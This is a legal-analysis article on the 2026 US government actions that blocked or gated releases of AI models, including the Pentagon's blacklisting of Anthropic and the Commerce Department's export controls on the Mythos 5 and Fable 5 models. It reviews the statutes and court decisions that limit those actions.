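# Legal Limits on Federal Power to Block or Gate AI Model Releases

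## What has the federal government done to AI releases, and which rules bind it?

In the United States, a company that has trained an AI model normally decides when to release it and who may use it. Congress requires no licence or approval for AI models as such, whereas a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. In 2026 the federal government began making some of these decisions itself, one model at a time. The Commerce Department started in June with export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad or to foreigners. Officials then turned to requests and an unpublished review framework.

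A *release veto* is a federal decision to block a model's release or to withdraw the model afterwards. *Gating* allows release only to approved users, after a wait, or on conditions. A developer could challenge either in court on four main grounds: that no statute authorized the decision, that it was arbitrary, that the developer got no fair notice or hearing, and that it violated the freedom of speech. The events of 2026 begin with a related dispute over whether the Pentagon could blacklist one AI developer as a supplier, in which judges have already weighed all four kinds of argument.

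### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes the Claude family of AI models. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

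On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

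The next afternoon, in a post on Truth Social, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. He signed the formal paperwork on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the following day. By then the Treasury, the General Services Administration and other agencies had begun cutting off Claude.

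None of this barred Anthropic from releasing its models. It could still sell them to anyone who did no business with the military, and deciding what the Pentagon buys is different from deciding what a company may publish. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying it within weeks. At that stage, Anthropic was restricting access by choice.

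### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May the White House pulled a planned executive order on AI. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government networks, but section 3 addresses AI releases. It gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days for two tasks.

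They had to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold, set by the director of the NSA, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development crosses the threshold, work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. The order sets no timetable for the later release to the general public.

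Developers would most like to rely on section 3(c), which provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for building, publishing or releasing new models. But 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give departments. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not win a lawsuit just by showing that officials had run a mandatory licensing scheme despite 3(c). The text would still be useful evidence that the order itself gives officials no such power.

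The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary scheme misses whatever a major developer declines to submit. It added that thirty days may be too short to find the risks. It also suggested that Congress might consider the order alongside the administration's other approaches, citing an event ten days after the signing as an example.

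### The letter of 12 June

In early June Anthropic offered two new models, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a Commerce licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did.

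The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order formally restricted only foreigners' access, but in effect it also blocked the models' release to Americans.

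Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce require a single company to get a licence for specified exports without public rulemaking. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this step unprecedented, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (18 June 2026) called it a significant new application of export control powers. Whether giving someone access to a model over the internet counts as an "export" is a separate and difficult question.

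Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that he did not explain why they were necessary. Reuters, which also obtained the letter, reported that he cited the risk of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Both accounts probably describe the same passage. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the letter, notes that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses but did not explain which such uses the models made possible.

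The facts came out through press reports, which give two versions of events. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Amazon had raised concerns about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. A senior official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's "recklessness" over the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Amodei also resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove (2026) cites in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

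Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow flaw justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a statutory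 process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The accounts agree that somebody had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told the government. They disagree about how much that mattered and how the company behaved, and there is little public evidence on either question. The charge of recklessness rests on an unnamed official, and Anthropic was defending its own product, although outsiders could test its comparison with GPT-5.5. More is on record about how Commerce reached the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

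### Partial clearance, withdrawal and the turn to requests

The controls lasted eighteen days. On 23 June a customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, finding that the company had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to revisit the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Axios noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

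This was a clear case of gating, since a cabinet secretary chose by name who could use a commercial product. It ended on 30 June, when Lutnick announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands.

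The same day, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could test them for weaknesses, and to assign research teams to government priorities. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared playbook for responding to them. Lutnick did not publicly make the withdrawal conditional on these promises. But his letter of 26 June had already recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and the promises of 30 June seem connected to the end of the controls.

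The government also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model. No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public. Axios reported that OpenAI went through government reviews and called them unsustainable.

In July the practice seems to have spread from single models to the developers' standing lists of partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration now dictated which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had run its own list under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak; both lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the report deserves some caution, though it fits what Lutnick had done openly in June.

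The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and the administration has a framework of that date but has not published it. A developer that takes part may learn what officials expect of it, but its competitors, its customers and the public cannot compare any particular decision with a written standard. That will matter for nearly every legal argument about these decisions. Whether the framework has any legal force is a separate question, which depends partly on what it means for a company to agree.

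### Two lawsuits over the blacklisting

Anthropic never had to litigate the June letter to a judgment, because Commerce withdrew it. The blacklisting did reach judgment, twice, with opposite results.

The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that there were two cases because the Pentagon sent two letters, each invoking a different statute. One letter invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law for national security systems, and Anthropic could challenge that letter in an ordinary federal trial court. The other invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 Act must go directly and exclusively to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 covers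 the same sort of conduct by "any person".

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California, it challenged the President's post, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The district court suspended all three on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case proceeds. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled in the parallel case. The district court gave its final judgment on 27 August. Anthropic won its First Amendment and due process claims, and its claims that the designation was unlawful and arbitrary. It lost its claim that the President had acted wholly outside his powers, and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. It is unclear whether the government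 has appealed the August judgment.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history compiled from court records. The judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. They heard argument on 19 May. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the Pentagon reconsidered its designation in early June and upheld it. Anthropic filed a second petition, and the court joined it to the first.

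On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected the statutory, procedural and constitutional challenges. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court (*en banc*). The court had not decided that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

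For now, the section 4713 exclusion stands, while the district court has found the section 3252 designation unlawful. The rulings carry different weight as precedent. A trial court's decision binds only the parties to the case, but a published D.C. Circuit decision binds the trial court in Washington, where Legion Legaltech sued and where many other challenges to federal agencies are filed. A developer fighting a release veto would therefore have good reason to sue elsewhere.

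### The rules that bind the government

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. To require a licence, the Commerce Department must cite a statute, and in June Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act and the regulations under it. Presidents face much the same limit. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman's power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers they have but cannot give them new ones, so Executive Order 14409 could not have created a licence for AI models on its own, even without section 3(c).

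The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, or APA, sets procedures that agencies must follow and lets people whom an agency has harmed ask a court to review what it did. Review normally requires *final agency action*, a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. The court then looks at the *administrative record*, the documents and evidence that the agency had when it made the decision. The court can set the decision aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required procedure or acted in a way that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Arbitrary-and-capricious review is deferential, which means the judge asks whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation that the evidence supports, not whether the decision was the best one.

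How much procedure an agency must follow depends a good deal on whether it is making a rule or deciding a case. A rule usually applies to everyone in a category from now on, as a published cyber threshold for all new models would. Before issuing one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the important ones, though the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions. Under the APA, a decision about one party, including the grant or refusal of a licence, is an *order* and often requires far less procedure. The Constitution, by contrast, can require more procedure for decisions about individuals than for general rules. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to be heard individually on a measure that affects everyone alike. It distinguished cases where officials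 single out a few people on grounds particular to them; the letter of 12 June named one company and two of its products.

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so nobody can bring an APA claim against a presidential order itself. Challengers usually sue the departments that carry out the order instead, as Anthropic did in its California case. The company brought APA claims against Hegseth's announcement and designation, and against the agencies that had dropped Claude on the President's instructions. It challenged the President's own directive under the Constitution and through an *ultra vires* claim, which argues that an official acted wholly outside the powers that Congress gave. Courts accept that argument only in narrow cases. If White House staff choose which companies may use an AI model, a challenger may struggle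 to find any agency decision to attack.

Congress can also exempt a whole subject from the APA. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the one formal release veto of 2026, exempts most functions under it from the APA's procedures and judicial review provisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

The Constitution still applies where the APA does not. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process, and the First Amendment protects speech, whichever statute officials invoke and whether or not Congress has exempted them from ordinary review. Constitutional claims also have a practical advantage, because the district court in California held that it could look beyond the administrative record in deciding them. It could therefore consider sworn statements about the 24 February meeting and an email sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the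 formal designation. In that email, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic told him "I think we are very close here".

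## Does any law outside export control let the government block a model?

Under section 558(b) of the APA, an agency may not impose a sanction or issue an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The APA defines a sanction to include any "prohibition, requirement, limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person", which covers a release veto and most kinds of gating. The agency must first point to a statute that gives it the power, so a developer relying on this section does not need to show that the model is safe. In *American Bus Association v. Slater* (2000), for example, the D.C. Circuit struck down a Transportation Department rule that made bus companies compensate disabled passengers, because Congress had not given the department the power to order such payments.

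The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied section 558(b) to the agencies that dropped Claude after the President's post. The agencies argued that they had done "internal IT housekeeping" and had issued no order or sanction. Judge Rita Lin ruled against nine of them, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon, because Anthropic could no longer count them as clients or seek their business. She ruled for five others, including Commerce and NASA, because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision.

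This ruling is less helpful than it seems to a developer facing a release veto. Lin found the orders unauthorised because they carried out a directive that violated the First and Fifth Amendments. She did not find that the agencies lacked statutory power to change suppliers. Her ruling on Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic is more relevant, because the government conceded that no statute supported the ban and she held that it exceeded his authority.

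The export-control statute exempts Commerce from section 558, but officials would need another source of power to block a model outside export control. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a memo for the think tank Institute for Law & AI, rated the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law as the most promising sources, along with export controls. It also concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would "almost certainly require new legislation".

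### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the basis for most US economic sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" many kinds of transactions, as long as they involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

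These words could plausibly cover a foreign customer's access to an American model. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. A foreign property interest is much harder to find when an American company offers its own model to Americans. But if the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, a ban on foreign users could still shut the model off for everyone, as happened in June.

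IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that bars the President from restricting the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. In 2020 two federal trial courts relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion Legaltech, the customer that sued over the June letter, has argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials too.

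The government would reply that the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only materials that already exist. A model's answer does not exist until a user asks for it. Published model weights would therefore fit the exemption better than a chat service, although a court might decide that weights are more like a machine than a publication. The exemption also leaves out some exports that other laws control.

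Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019, uses IEEPA to protect the supply chain for information and communications technology. It lets Commerce prohibit dealings in technology "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied" by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software, and might use it against a Chinese AI model, but the power is poorly suited to a model built by an American company. The order is also subject to IEEPA's limits, and the TikTok restrictions failed even though they relied on the same declared emergency.

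### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the President direct industrial production. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude. Using it to block a release would serve roughly the opposite purpose.

Section 101 gives the President two main powers. He can make a company accept defence contracts and perform them before its other work, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The definition of national defence, which the Mercatus Center quotes, covers homeland security and emergency preparedness as well as weapons, so a cyber threat to power stations or hospitals would probably qualify.

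The allocation power gives the government its best argument for gating under this Act. Officials could treat access to a powerful model as a service and reserve it temporarily for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. But allocation normally means deciding who gets a limited supply, and a release veto gives the model to nobody. Section 101(b) also bars the President from using these powers to control the "general distribution of any material in the marketplace" unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. A finding that a model is dangerous would not satisfy either test. The government could reply that this limit applies only to materials and that access to a model is a service, but it would still have to explain how a ban counts as allocation.

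The Act more firmly supports demands for information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require companies building especially large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety tests, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Such a reporting duty can warn officials about a model, but the company still decides whether to release it.

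Lawfare, a legal publication on national security, discussed whether the President could make vetting mandatory under the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or the Communications Act of 1934. It said the last two could be dismissed fairly easily. Section 606 of the Communications Act gives the President wartime and emergency powers over radio stations and communications networks. Bullock also ranked it below the other candidates.

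### Procurement exclusion

The two procurement laws in the Anthropic litigation let the government exclude a risky supplier from federal purchasing. According to Lawfare, their only publicly reported use before Anthropic was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order covered only intelligence contracts.

The courts disagree about who counts as a risk. Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. Section 4713 lists sabotage and malicious changes to a product, but the list ends with "or otherwise manipulate", which the D.C. Circuit majority read as requiring no hostile motive. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the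 Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a supplier that builds its own usage limits into a model can be a supply chain risk.

Judge Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Her objection seems strong because the other verbs in the list describe attacks on a system. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after using "an adversary" in the earlier law.

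Under either reading, these laws do not let the government control model releases. Once officials find a risk under section 4713, they can refuse to contract with the supplier and keep its product out of subcontracts for the agency. Section 3252 is narrower because it covers only national security systems. Mayer Brown (2026) advised in March that the contract clauses under section 3252 "apply only to the performance of covered defense contracts" and leave contractors free to use Claude in their other work.

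Exclusion can still cost a company a lot of money. In the California case, Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if the court let them take effect again. A developer might delay a model to avoid such a loss, even though neither statute lets officials order the delay.

### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A developer that claims its safeguards stop a certain attack could break this law if the claim is false or the developer has no reasonable evidence for it. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the same deception standards to claims about AI as to claims about other products. An honest warning about a dangerous model would defeat most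 deception cases.

The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no false claim. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A model that helped criminals empty people's bank accounts might meet this test, but a risk to military secrets would be much harder to describe as an injury to consumers.

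The FTC can also obtain strong remedies. In 2023 it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It can ask a federal judge for an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law, so it might try to stop a model before release. But it would have to give the judge evidence about a particular practice. The Act does not require developers to submit their models to the FTC before release.

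### How judges read these statutes

Until 2024, judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that rule and told judges to use their independent judgment about what a statute means. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently for a long time, which would not be true of a new theory that "allocate" includes "forbid".

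*Loper Bright* also recognised that Congress sometimes leaves a decision to the executive, for instance with a word such as "appropriate". Judges then decide where the discretion ends and whether the official used it reasonably. Under the Defense Production Act, a court might well defer to the President on whether a particular allocation would help national defence, but it would decide for itself whether blocking a model counts as an allocation.

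Developers could also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that vague statutory wording did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power generation across the country away from coal. A power of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher argued in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that this doctrine and other rules of administrative law require Congress to legislate before agencies can license AI models. Their view carries some weight because they support such licensing.

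The government could answer that holding back one product for a few weeks is much less drastic than reorganising an industry. But judges would probably consider the power officials claimed as well as the single decision. If officials can read a statute as allowing them to block one model because it is too capable, they could apply that reading to every frontier developer.

The most recent major test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the statute's words "regulate" and "importation" to tax goods from nearly every country. The majority found that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs or duties when it means to allow them. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and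 Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

This decision gives developers less help against a ban on foreign access than its result suggests. Congress left tariffs out of IEEPA but included the words "prevent or prohibit", and the majority cited prohibiting transactions as an example of what the statute allows. The decision is more useful against a domestic ban. Roberts gave weight to the fact that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, and a developer could make the same argument if a President used an old emergency law to keep American software from Americans.

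### Does national security call for a broader reading?

Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined, wrote that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He argued that Congress deliberately gives Presidents broad powers in this field because it cannot foresee every foreign threat. He cited *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), where the Court said that Congress must "paint with a brush broader" in foreign affairs than at home.

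He also relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which may be the most useful case for a government defending a release veto. An American citizen had been captured after joining the Taliban, and the military was holding him inside the United States. Congress had authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but had not mentioned detention. The principal opinion held that it did not need to. General words can therefore support a drastic power even over a citizen at home. But withholding a commercial product from the public, unlike capturing and holding enemy fighters, is not a traditional part of war.

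Roberts rejected a general exception to the major questions doctrine for emergencies or foreign affairs. His main reason was that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power over peacetime tariffs, and he left open how courts should treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Because the justices were divided, a developer probably could not count on a majority to apply the doctrine in a case about foreign access. Its case would be stronger if the order also kept the model from Americans, although the government would argue that foreign spies could access any model sold to the public.

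Judges also defer to the executive more readily on national security facts than on the meaning of a statute. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon "more deference" on its security assessments but interpreted the wording of section 4713 independently. Lin held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic even with "maximum deference." If a court accepted that a model was dangerous, it would still have to find a statute that allowed the government to block it.

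### What can the President do by order alone?

Courts usually begin with Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, which describes three situations. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. When Congress has been silent, he must rely on his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the legality of his action may depend on events. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put Truman's seizure of the steel mills in this last group because Congress had provided other ways of handling labour disputes.

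The President has considerable freedom over the government's own conduct. He can tell agencies to test models and invite developers to cooperate, as Executive Order 14409 mostly does. He also has some freedom over what agencies buy. Anthropic claimed that he had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude. Lin rejected that claim because the company had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She still barred the agencies from carrying out the order, on the ground that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

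An order telling a private developer to withhold a model is much closer to Truman's order. If the President relied on IEEPA to restrict informational materials, or on the Defense Production Act to control general distribution without the required findings, he would be acting against limits set by Congress, which is when his power is weakest. If he cited no statute, the case would probably fall in the zone of twilight, since Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden such orders.

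The government could then cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In that case the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the US embassy hostages, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Presidents have no similar history of stopping American companies from releasing software at home. Without that history, the government would have to argue mainly from the President's role as commander in chief, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Youngstown* while American troops were fighting in Korea.

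## Can export controls be used to shut off access to a model?

The Commerce Department has a stronger legal basis than agencies that rely on the laws above. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), tells the executive branch to control exports of commodities, software and technology, and lets Commerce require licences for them. Congress listed attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers that controls should address, which helps justify controls on a model that can find security flaws. But the Act covers only exports, which do not include selling a model to an American in the United States. The letter of 12 June worked as a release veto only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones.

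Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text in the News Times reprint. Such a license covers the specific transactions an exporter describes in its application. That suits a shipment of chips to one factory better than a model like Fable, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists four acts that now needed a license: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

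Commerce fairly regularly uses "is informed" letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act also requires Commerce to set up ways of informing people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. Objecting that Lutnick wrote to one company would therefore not help a challenger. Stronger objections concern the two provisions he cited and his assumption that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

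### Emerging technology

Lutnick first cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce place "interim controls" on emerging and foundational technologies. The power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", through a process that the President leads and in which Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

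The government's best reply is that the same provision gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, so Congress evidently expected Commerce to use letters before it had written full regulations. Commerce could add that the public has already had a chance to comment. In November 2018 it published a list of possible emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, and asked how to identify the ones that mattered. But the notice did not identify any that did, and it came more than seven years before Mythos 5 existed.

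On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Rep. Liccardo's office published their questions. At his July hearing, Under Secretary Kessler defended the lack of interagency review by saying that State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not formally approve "is informed" letters. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, S&P Global reported.

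Kessler's answer is reasonable for "is informed" letters in general, but it does not address section 4817, under which the government can control a technology only after an interagency process has identified it. Lutnick's first ground therefore looks weak unless an unpublished process had already identified these models or a category that included them.

### Military intelligence

Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that Commerce issues under the Act. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user connected with certain countries. The rule covers Belarus, Burma,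 Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence "end use" means developing, operating or repairing military equipment in support of a military intelligence service. A military-intelligence "end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. Russia's GRU plainly meets the second definition, though its use of Fable to look for flaws in American software might not meet the first. Commerce therefore had a sensible basis for keeping the models away from some foreign users.

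A ban on every foreign person is much harder to justify on that basis. The Act defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. That includes a Canadian hospital and a Japanese engineer who works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. The regulation was written for spies, and neither of them belongs to an intelligence service such as the GRU. It also tells Commerce to review applications with a "presumption of denial", so the hospital and the engineer would each have faced a likely refusal.

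Commerce would answer that the regulation covers the risk of *diversion*, in which an item sold to a harmless customer ends up with a dangerous one. A Russian officer could open an account in a friendly country or pay someone there to do it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the letter, pointed out that users can fake their location with a commercial privacy service, which helps Commerce explain why a ban limited to Russia and China might not have worked. But the institute also noted that nothing stopped an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner, so restricting access by nationality is a poor way to prevent diversion.

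Mayer Brown thought in June that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a risk, but that a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, was "without precedent". That seems right. The regulation probably supports a letter about particular countries or suspicious groups of users, but Commerce would have to read "specific exports" very broadly to cover every foreign person.

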